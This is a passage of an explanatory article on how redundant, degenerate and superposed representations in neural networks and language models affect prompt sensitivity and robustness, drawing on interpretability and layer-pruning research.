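# Redundant representations in neural networks and whether they make behaviour unstable

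## What redundancy, overlap and instability mean in a neural network

Redundancy in a neural network means that more than one part of the network holds the same information or performs the same function. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a good deal of it. They are also known to sometimes give a different answer when a user rewords a question or merely changes its layout. Whether redundancy makes a model more or less stable depends on the kind of redundancy and the kind of instability, because both words cover several different things. A model with several overlapping ways to answer might switch between them, but the overlap might also make it more dependable, as spare parts usually do for a machine.

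### From a prompt to an answer

A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which are set during training. It then adds up the products and passes the total through a non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation, which can change from one prompt to the next while the weights stay the same.

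Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should continue with "Rome". The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. At the word "in", a head computes how much weight to give each earlier word and takes information mainly from those with high weight, here perhaps "Colosseum". MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time. Researchers often treat them as a kind of memory in which one set of weights detects a pattern and another outputs the associated knowledge (Zhang, Zhang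 and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

Neither kind of component replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

h_L = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summing over layers k = 1 to L

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_L is the stream after L layers. The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for any one prompt does little more than rescale the contributions.

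At the last position the model compares the final stream with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, its logit, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. The score of the correct answer minus the score of a named rival is the logit margin:

m = logit("Rome") − logit("Paris")

If the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" are 14 and 11, the margin is 3, and the model gives "Rome" e³ times the probability of "Paris", or about 20 times. A negative margin puts "Paris" ahead. Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is a sum too, apart from the rescaling. Every head and MLP layer contributes a positive or negative amount, so a researcher can work out how much each one raised or lowered the margin.

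A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is an Italian landmark". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour, such as recalling which city a landmark is in.

### Local and distributed representation

The simplest way for a network to represent the Colosseum would be to reserve one neuron for it. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called this a local representation. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many neurons represents each item, and each neuron is part of the patterns for many items. A distributed representation is not necessarily redundant, because half of a pattern may be too little to identify the item.

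Hinton and colleagues illustrated the benefit of distributed representations with a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern has many of the same units, so the network's predictions about gorillas change too, without any extra mechanism. When two items are unrelated, the same effect is an error, which Hinton and colleagues called interference. A designer can eliminate interference by giving every item a pattern perpendicular to all the others, but this also eliminates the useful generalisation.

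They also calculated how much sharing a network can afford. Suppose that each intermediate unit responds to w different words and supports every semantic feature that any of those words has. A word activates u such units, and a feature counts as present only if all u of them support it. If a fraction p of all words has a certain feature, then the chance that it appears for a word that lacks it is

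f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w − 1)]^u

If ten units are active and each is shared by twenty words, a feature that one word in a hundred has will wrongly appear to be present about 2.5 times in a hundred million. For a feature that one word in ten has, the same formula gives about 23 per cent. Errors from sharing units therefore rise quickly as features become more common.

A small simulation tested how damage affects such a network. It linked 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings through 20 intermediate units, each serving many words, and after long training it was right 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, whereas a local scheme would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced the exact meaning of another word. The damage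 therefore caused few errors, but most were well-formed wrong answers, which is also how a language model's errors tend to look from outside.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neurons and attention heads in modern networks respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such components polysemantic.

### Four arrangements that look alike

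If forty neurons in a late layer all become active when the text concerns an Italian landmark, each with a small error of its own, they are copies. Later layers add them up, and the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and of typical size σ, the average of n copies has a typical error of σ/√n, so losing a few of the forty increases the error only slightly.

Overlap, where features share dimensions, is nearly the opposite of redundancy. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so one neuron might be active for both Italian landmarks and cooking verbs. There may be no spare copy of either feature. The problem is that a prompt about the Colosseum also weakly activates the cooking feature.

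A network can also learn the same concept several times, in separate parts that serve different contexts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this fracture and gives the example of a network with one module that does arithmetic for calculus and another that does it for physics. These modules duplicate a skill, but only one may be running on a given problem, so there would be no outputs to average. Improving the calculus module also does not change the physics module.

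Competing routes favour different answers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum has moved to Paris. The Colosseum is in", a route that copies from the prompt favours "Paris", while a route that recalls stored facts favours "Rome". If recall adds 4 to the margin for "Rome" and copying subtracts 3.5, "Rome" wins by 0.5. If a rewording strengthens the copying route by a fifth, copying subtracts 4.2 and the answer flips to "Paris". To create a case of this kind, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt under one cue and to answer from a memorised table under another. In six of the trained models, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components.

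Nothing stops a large model from having all four arrangements at once, even in the same layer.

Biologists use the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, a definition Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally gave in a 2001 review. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article on the immune system, illustrates the idea with boats. A twin-engine boat has redundancy in the engineer's narrow sense, and a boat with sails and oars has degeneracy. Both boats meet the broader definition of redundancy, which requires only that the same function be present in more than one part. They differ in what can disable them, since bad fuel stops both engines but oars still work when there is no wind for the sails. However, sails and oars respond differently to a change in the wind, so a boat that relies on whichever is working will not move in quite the same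 way from day to day. Two degenerate routes in a network could likewise agree on most prompts and give different outputs on unusual ones.

### Three kinds of instability

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output when the wording or format of a prompt changes but its meaning does not. For example, "The Colosseum is in" and "The city where the Colosseum stands is" should both lead to "Rome". It is hard to reword a prompt without changing its meaning at all, so some measured sensitivity is a reasonable response to a real difference in emphasis.

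An attacker can search for the small change that does the most harm. If the margin responds roughly linearly to disturbances of a vector with d dimensions, a disturbance in the worst direction moves the margin about √d times as far as a typical random one of the same size. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the factor is about 64. A model's answer can therefore stay the same through thousands of accidental disturbances but change under a single chosen one, so good results on ordinary rewordings are weak evidence that the model will resist an attack.

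Outputs can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Much of this variation is intentional, since chatbots usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability. Outputs still vary when operators turn this off and always take the top-scoring token, a setting known as temperature zero. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding affects the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab: a server processes each prompt in a batch with other users' prompts, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The resulting tiny differences change the chosen token only when the top two scores are nearly equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

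A model can be stable in one of these respects and unstable in another. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to select genes from experimental data and found that two similarly worded prompts led to different selections, even when each prompt gave highly stable results over repeated runs. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so wording alone may not explain the whole gap. Even so, getting the same answer from repeated runs of a prompt does not guarantee the same answer when the prompt is reworded.

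In all these cases, the answer flips when the disturbance moves the margin past zero. Whether that happens depends on the size of the disturbance, how strongly the network passes it on, and how large the margin was to begin with. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that two rewrites can both shift a model's internal state a long way while only one of them changes the answer. A large internal change alone is therefore poor evidence of instability. In the same paper, a short description based on the three quantities above predicted which correct answers would turn wrong, including for types of rewrite not used to fit it.

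### Removing parts and swapping them

Researchers use ablation to learn which components an answer depends on. They remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative, and measure how the answer changes. A crude version replaces the output with zeros. Zero has no special meaning inside a network and may itself disrupt later layers, so a milder version uses the component's average output over many prompts.

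Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the margin of "Rome" over "Paris" shrinks sharply, that component carried information about the landmark in the prompt. The test cannot pick out components that respond to what the two prompts share, such as their language. To find those, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

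The direction of the patch also matters. Putting an activation from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose that either of two heads can supply "Rome" without the other. Corrupting one head changes nothing, because the other still works, so an experimenter who runs only the necessity test will conclude that neither head matters. The sufficiency test detects both, because restoring either head brings the answer back. When the answer needs both heads together, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one disrupts the answer.

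A part that researchers can remove without harm may well be in use. After an ablation, other components may change their output and make up for part of what was lost, which is known as self-repair. If a head contributes 2 to the margin and the rest of the network adds 1.4 once it is gone, the margin drops by only 0.6. A large margin can also hide the effect of an ablation. Removing a head that contributes 1 to a margin of 3 may not change the word the model prints, but it leaves the answer closer to a tie, so a smaller disturbance would flip it. The change in margin is therefore usually more informative than whether the answer survived.

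### Two opposed claims

Kumar and colleagues argue that overlap does harm. In their account, training splits one concept into disconnected pieces that are used in different contexts, and these pieces become entangled with unrelated functions. A change of subject matter that should be irrelevant can then make the network use a worse piece. Their example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed in all three when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer did this. The example fits their account, but a single adding mechanism that received a poorer signal from animal words would produce the same errors, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone what was happening inside the model.

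*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite case in image classifiers with a sufficiently wide last layer. Groups of neurons in these classifiers carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. The network in effect averages over these groups, and its error on new images falls as their number grows. There is some support from biology, where both duplicate and degenerate parts help organisms survive damage.

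These two bodies of work disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they concern different arrangements. The groups that Doimo and colleagues describe are all active on the same image. The pieces that Kumar and colleagues describe take turns. Averaging has limits too. If the errors of n copies have correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

When ρ is 0.5, even a million copies leave half of the original variance. A reworded prompt changes the input to every copy at once, so it may well push them all in the same direction. The copies would then give little protection against rewording, even if they protect well against independent noise. The argument that redundancy is harmful is also incomplete, because separate pieces cause trouble only if a rewording switches between them and they then disagree.

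One way to test whether redundancy makes answers unstable is to change the amount of redundancy in one model, hold its accuracy and typical margin roughly constant, and count how many answers flip under rewording. This is better than comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model may have more redundancy, larger margins and better training data, any of which could steady its answers. If copies steady the output, deleting some of them should produce more flips. If competing routes cause the flips, removing the route that favours the wrong answer should make the answers agree across wordings. Patching between two wordings that lead to different answers can also help show whether the model switched routes. It probably did if different components carry the answer under each wording. If the same components carry it with a smaller margin under one wording, the cause lies elsewhere,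 perhaps in how the model processed the words before recall began.

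## How training produces many copies of the same information

Gradient descent, the procedure that sets a network's weights, produces copies of the same information without being designed to. It starts from random weights and measures the error of the network's predictions as a single number, the loss. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the network's output, not on how many neurons produced it.

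### Why gradient descent leaves duplicates in place

Suppose two neurons respond to Italian landmarks with the same activation a, and weights w₁ and w₂ connect them to the logit of "Rome". Together they add

(w₁ + w₂) · a

to that logit. Only the sum matters, so weights of 3 and 0 do no better than 1.5 and 1.5. The gradient is the same for both weights too. If the logit is too low, both grow, and they stop growing once their sum is large enough. Nothing removes the second neuron.

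This is common in wide layers, which have more neurons than the task needs. With random starting weights, several neurons will respond slightly to the same useful signal from the outset, and gradient descent then strengthens all of them at once. The random start also makes the copies imperfect, which is useful because each neuron keeps some errors of its own. Two neurons with identical starting weights would receive identical updates throughout training and end up making the same errors. Doimo and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for two-layer networks with unlimited training data, the best solutions are networks whose neurons duplicate the key features.

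Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squared weights, can leave duplicate neurons in place. A single outgoing weight of 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four outgoing weights of 1 add only 4 in total. The real reduction is smaller, because each extra neuron's incoming weights also add to the penalty. In a simple two-layer network whose neurons output zero for negative totals and pass positive ones through, the two effects cancel once training has balanced the incoming and outgoing weights. The penalty is then the same for one neuron as for many, and any independent noise in the neurons favours many.

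Dropout encourages duplication more directly, by switching off a random selection of neurons at each training step. If each neuron is off half the time, a feature that depends on one neuron is missing in half of the steps, but a feature with copies in four neurons disappears completely in only one step in sixteen. Duplication does not require dropout, however, since Doimo and colleagues found copies in networks they had trained without it.

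### Short paths through deep networks

Copies can also accumulate from layer to layer. In 2016 the most accurate image classifiers were residual networks, whose blocks add their output to a running total just as the layers of a transformer do. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out what this addition implies. If block i computes f_i, the running total after two blocks is

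y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

In a network with two blocks, the input can reach the output through both blocks, through either one alone, or through neither. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths.

Veit and colleagues trained a residual network of 54 blocks to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes. They then deleted one block at a time without retraining. Most deletions made no noticeable difference, though deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image had a modest effect. When they did the same to VGG, an older design without the additive shortcuts, accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they deleted. VGG has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it, whereas deleting a block from a residual network removes half of its paths. When they deleted ten blocks from the residual network,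 about one path in a thousand remained, but it still classified roughly 80 per cent of the images correctly.

Such a network learns mostly through its short paths, because a gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. In a network of 110 layers, most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Each block therefore learns mainly to improve the output through a short chain of other blocks, which probably makes it less dependent on any particular one of them.

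The paths share the same 54 blocks, and a fault in one block affects half the paths, so counting them as 2⁵⁴ copies would be a mistake.

### Clones in wide image classifiers

The clearest measured case of copying comes from Doimo and colleagues, who found groups of matching neurons in image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the last layer's neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured the error on new images without retraining. They tried 500 random subsets of each size.

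Above a critical size, a subset of neurons did about as well as a complete network of the same width. The critical size was about 50 neurons out of 512 for telling odd from even handwritten digits, 100 out of 512 for CIFAR-10, and 200 out of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. These layers therefore held roughly ten, five and five copies of what the task required. Each copy, which Doimo and colleagues call a clone, is a group of neurons, and almost any large enough group will do. They could reconstruct the full layer almost perfectly from one clone, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated from neuron to neuron. As the subset grew, its error approached that of an ensemble of 20 separate networks. The gap shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the subset's size, the same rate at which an average improves as independent measurements are added.

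Clones formed only in networks that were trained with weight decay and fit their training images perfectly. Without weight decay, the leftover errors stayed correlated and the square-root pattern disappeared. One network reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and the larger subsets of its neurons reached it over the next 20 passes. Widening only the last layer did not produce clones if the rest of the network was too narrow. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with a thousand classes, even a last layer of 8,192 neurons had no clones, and that network still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images.

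This last result limits how far the finding extends to language models. A model trained on trillions of words still predicts many of them incorrectly, so by this criterion we should not expect its layers to split into such clean copies.

### Redundancy that depends on the task

A layer with no clones for its original task can still hold far more information than an easier task needs. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) examined 30 image models, most of them trained on ImageNet. They trained a simple linear classifier for a new task on a random subset of neurons from the layer before the output, and compared it with one trained on the whole layer. A classifier using a fifth of the 2,048 neurons in that layer of ResNet50 came within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

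Nanda and colleagues measured redundancy as the share of a layer's neurons they could discard at random while keeping a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy. With that fraction set at 90 per cent, three of the models compare as follows.

| Model (neurons in the layer) | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Flowers, 102 classes | Pets, 37 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (384) | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
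| ResNet50 (2,048) | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 (4,096) | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

How much of the same ResNet50 layer looks expendable depends on the task, ranging from almost all of it for classifying pets to hardly any for flowers. Redundancy was also higher after training on a larger collection of images, and higher still after adversarial training, in which the images include small alterations chosen to fool the network. It fell as the layer became narrower, and a version of ResNet50 with only eight neurons in that layer needed more than 90 per cent of them. Nanda and colleagues also varied the strength of dropout from 0.1 to 0.8, which made almost no difference.

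They also tested why nearly any subset of neurons works. Once k exceeded about 20 per cent of the layer, k random neurons gave roughly the same accuracy as the k directions along which the layer's activations vary most. The activations evidently vary in relatively few directions, and each neuron picks up a mixture of them. The layer is therefore closer to a distributed representation with spare capacity than to a set of duplicate neurons.

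Because a new classifier was trained on each subset of neurons, the experiment measured what information the subset contained, not what the original network would output after losing the other neurons. Doimo and colleagues' test without retraining is stricter. Dropping neurons also reduced accuracy mainly on a few classes, which the average accuracies don't show.

### What averaging can cancel

The earlier formula for the average of correlated copies follows from counting terms. Take k copies of a signal, each with an error of variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The variance of the sum of the errors has k terms of s², one for each copy, and k(k − 1) terms of r s², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

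[k s² + k(k − 1) r s²] / k² = s² (r + (1 − r)/k)

With eight copies and independent errors, r is 0 and the variance falls to 0.125 s². The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 35 per cent of a single copy's. With r at 0.8, the variance is (0.8 + 0.2/8) s², or 0.825 s², and the typical error is 91 per cent of a single copy's. At that correlation, eight copies reduce the variance only as much as about 1.2 independent copies would.

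The value of r depends on the disturbance. Noise that arises separately inside each neuron gives an r near zero, but rewording a prompt can raise r by weakening the landmark signal that all the copies read from the residual stream. Doimo and colleagues measured nearly independent errors across ordinary test images, so their result is weak evidence about the value of r when someone rewords a prompt.

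### Duplicate neurons and similar layers in language models

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for duplicate neurons in two early language models, BERT and XLNet. They counted 9,984 neurons in each model, recorded every neuron's activation on about 44,000 words, grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together, and kept one from each group. Classifiers for a range of language tasks lost no accuracy on average using only 15 per cent of BERT's neurons or 8 per cent of XLNet's.

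These figures rest on a loose standard of similarity. The setting that produced them let neurons with a correlation of only about 0.3 share a group, and such neurons are hardly copies. At a stricter setting, about 95 per cent of the groups lay within one layer or in neighbouring layers. Some of the similarity between neighbouring layers follows from the network's design. Dalvi and colleagues counted each number in a layer's output as a neuron, and each layer adds to a running total, so its output is bound to resemble the previous layer's.

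Redundancy again varied with the task. For simple grammatical tasks such as labelling parts of speech, up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers (counting the initial word vectors) each held nearly all the information that all 13 held together, but no single layer did for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

More recently, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) investigated whether the many layers of current models do different jobs. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, they skipped one layer at a time in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B while it processed school arithmetic problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network barely changed what later layers computed, yet these layers were about as important for the word being predicted as the earlier ones. The late layers seem to make small, nearly independent corrections to the same prediction. The researchers also fitted linear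 maps between the layers of a shallower and a deeper version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more steps.

If many layers make roughly the same correction, their errors should partly cancel. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tested this by examining how loss changes with depth. Using about 200 training runs of various sizes from an earlier study, they separated out the part of the loss that depends on the number of layers ℓ. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ, with a fitted exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. In their account, each layer contributes an error of size about 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, their sum shrinks as 1/√ℓ, and the loss, which grows with the square of the total error, falls as 1/ℓ. If the errors all pointed the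 same way, their sum would not shrink with depth.

A similar curve could also arise if the layers followed a smooth path in small steps, with more layers giving finer steps. To tell the two mechanisms apart, Liu and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a deeper one. When the deeper network's layers formed a smooth path, the exponent approached 3 after full training. When its layers were unrelated to one another, the exponent stayed near 1, as in the language models. The language models' layers also changed the residual stream in nearly unrelated directions, which does not fit a smooth path. Averaging is therefore the likelier explanation, although Liu and colleagues do not rule out others. They also allow that layers may form groups with different purposes, with averaging inside each group.

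We cannot tell from the 1/ℓ curve how strongly the layers' errors correlate. By the formula above, extra copies do not reduce the error that the layers share. This shared error would appear in the fit as a constant, combined with the loss that no model can avoid.

### What happens when layers are removed

A layer may be removable because it does little, even if no other part of the model duplicates its work. In most current transformers, the residual stream grows faster with depth than each layer's output does, so a late layer may change the stream very little. When engineers delete layers to make a model cheaper to run, the results are often taken as evidence of redundancy, but they don't necessarily show it.

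Which layers look dispensable also depends on what the engineer measures. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed seven or nine layers from three models of about 8 billion parameters. They first chose the layers whose removal raised perplexity least. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token (a perplexity of 10 is like guessing among ten equally likely tokens). They also tried choosing the layers whose removal least reduced the margin between right and wrong answers on commonsense questions. Choosing by perplexity mostly removed a block of consecutive layers in the middle and later part of the network, while choosing by the answer margin removed scattered layers.

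When the simplest selection method was used to remove seven layers from Llama 3.1 8B, average perplexity rose from 10.3 to 21.0 if perplexity guided the choice of layers, and to 166 if question answering did. This last model still answered 62.5 per cent of test questions correctly, compared with 75.9 per cent for the intact model. The contrast was greater in Qwen3 8B, with a perplexity of 25 under one criterion and over 7,000 under the other. Kim and colleagues conclude that redundancy depends on the objective and the data, and is not a fixed property of the network. They also note that the damage from removing two layers together generally differs from the sum of the damage from removing each alone, so a list of layers that are individually expendable does not show which ones can be removed together.

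*Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) emphasises the architecture more and reports that similar layers form clusters whose arrangement differs between models. The two positions are compatible, because the architecture could determine which layers resemble each other while the task determines which of them the model can do without. Papers disagree more about where the redundant layers are. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers and found that, after the first layer, the damage increased with depth, so the shallow layers were the redundant ones. In the same experiment, moving the normalisation step within each layer made removing the shallow layers more damaging.

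Removing layers from a model can harm long reasoning much more than short answers. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers from Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy declined gradually on MMLU, which contains multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. On AIME24, which contains competition mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens to work through, accuracy fell to nearly zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. The damaged models often reached a sensible intermediate step, then endlessly repeated text or questioned that step in their output. Fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 worked examples did not restore the ability. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a pruned model lost 3.1 points on one mathematics test but 14.0 on the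 harder AIME problems.

A small increase in the error rate per token can greatly reduce a model's chance of completing a long output correctly. If a model has one chance in 10,000 of a fatal error at each token, it gets through 3,000 tokens without one about 74 per cent of the time. With one chance in 1,000, it does so about 5 per cent of the time. The difference would barely affect scores on a multiple-choice test. The removed layers may therefore have been averaging away errors that were too small to detect in a single answer.

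### One fact in several sets of neurons

Some researchers have looked for copies of individual facts by studying knowledge neurons, which are MLP neurons whose activation strongly affects the probability of the right answer for one fact. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found that, for some facts, the model could still express the fact as long as either of two different sets of these neurons was active. Suppressing both sets sharply lowered the probability of the right answer. The paper named them degenerate knowledge neurons, after degeneracy in biology.

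*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the definition to any number of sets of any size. Each set must be able to express the fact when only that set is active, and suppressing all the sets must remove the fact. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, suppressing some but not all of a fact's sets lowered the probability of the right answer by 9.3 per cent on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6 per cent. For one group of facts with four sets each, the figures were 12 and 92 per cent.

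The size of the contrast depends partly on the search. Chen and colleagues kept a set only if it could express the fact by itself, which favours sets that can substitute for one another. When they grouped the same kind of neurons with a standard clustering method, partial suppression lowered the probability by 34 per cent and full suppression by 39 per cent, which gives little sign of spare copies. The average fall of 55.6 per cent also left much of the probability intact in many cases, so other parts of the network presumably stored the fact too.

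Chen and colleagues then corrupted the questions by replacing, adding or deleting a token, as a typing error might. This lowered the probability of the right answer more when they had suppressed the degenerate sets than when they had suppressed the same number of random neurons. Doubling the activations of the degenerate sets also led the models to correctly answer some corrupted questions they had previously got wrong. This is direct evidence that degenerate sets can make an answer more stable, at least against typing errors, though part of the effect may simply come from a smaller logit margin.

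The sets differ in size and in how strongly their neurons connect, so they are more like different mechanisms for the same task than copies of one mechanism. Their errors may therefore correlate less than those of near-identical neurons, but these experiments did not measure this or test whether a natural rewording shifts the work from one set to another. When one attention head fails, others can similarly take over its function.

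### Functions with no spare copy

A network can be mostly redundant and still have parts with no substitute. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) changed single weights in Llama 2 13B, which has 13 billion weights. Multiplying one weight in a normalisation step by four reduced the output to meaningless strings. Random changes to weights at two other positions had no noticeable effect.

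Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated an earlier experiment on such "super weights". Setting the known ones to zero in OLMo-7B, an open research model, raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, and three other model families collapsed in a similar way. Nobody had located super weights in five further models, so the researchers zeroed the largest weights instead, which had no measurable effect. A large weight is therefore not necessarily critical. These five models may have no super weights, or choosing the largest weights may have missed them.

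The critical weights do not seem to store particular facts. In the smaller OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples Subramanian and colleagues tested. These weights probably serve some general purpose that the rest of the network depends on, so a model could store the Colosseum's location in several places and still be unable to output it without them. Which parameters are removed matters more than how many. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that removing the parameters that predict each token from the one just before it made the writing of Pythia 1B and GPT-2 large drastically worse, while removing a random set of the same size had little if any noticeable effect. However, rewording a prompt does not change the weights, so this kind of fragility does not by itself make a model sensitive to wording.

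Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for their most critical neurons. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched them off one by one, from the highest-ranked down, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In several models three neurons were enough, while others took more than twenty. The failure was usually sudden. They asked a 70-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for the capital of France. With one critical neuron off, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. With two off, the probability was 0.46, still higher than for any other token, so an experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that the model could do without both neurons. With the third off, the probability fell to 0.000005, and about 30,000 other tokens ranked higher.

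## How features that share neurons interfere with one another

Copies of a feature take up room that could hold other features, and networks usually have more features to store than dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Meta's Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and ResNet-18, a common image classifier, scores 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so ResNet-18 has to store the classes in superposition, with some interference between them.

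### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Sparsity imitates real text, in which most words have nothing to do with Italian landmarks. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

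h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with W_i and adds a bias b_i. The ReLU function then replaces a negative result with zero. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature i is

|W_i|² x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i, summing over all other features j

The first term is the feature's own value, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum is the interference, which is zero if the directions are perpendicular or the other features are zero.

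Suppose a network must store two features, "Italian landmark" and "cooking", in a single number. It can give them opposite directions, +1 and −1, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair. If a text contains only a landmark of strength 0.8, the number is 0.8. The landmark readout is 0.8 and the cooking readout is −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero, so both are correct. If the text also contains cooking of strength 0.3, the number falls to 0.5. The landmark readout is then 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the cooking readout is zero instead of 0.3. When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only one text in 400.

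The ReLU is essential to this arrangement. In a version of the network without it, the training loss is roughly

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises with every overlap, positive or negative. Elhage and colleagues found that extra features are never worth their cost in this version, so the network keeps only the most important ones, one per dimension. With the ReLU, and with a single feature active at full strength, the second sum becomes

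Σ I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

With a ReLU, a negative overlap causes no false activation, and neither does a small positive overlap if the bias is negative enough. A bias of −0.1 removes any false activation up to 0.1. It also subtracts 0.1 from true activations, which the network offsets by lengthening its directions slightly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that, for two features sharing one dimension, a readout with a ReLU recovers nearly all of the variation in each as the features become rarer, while the best linear readout recovers half.

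Elhage and colleagues trained such networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if the directions have length 1, an active feature adds 0.31 to each neighbour's readout. The network needs a negative bias to suppress this.

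### Shared neurons are not spare copies

In superposition, different features share neurons. This does not duplicate any one feature, so there are no copies to average. The error in the landmark readout comes from the other content of the text, so it is the same each time the model processes that text.

Copies and superposition may even compete for space. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained small networks with dropout, which encourages copies. They then extracted each layer's features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. From these they calculated the number of effective features,

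F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

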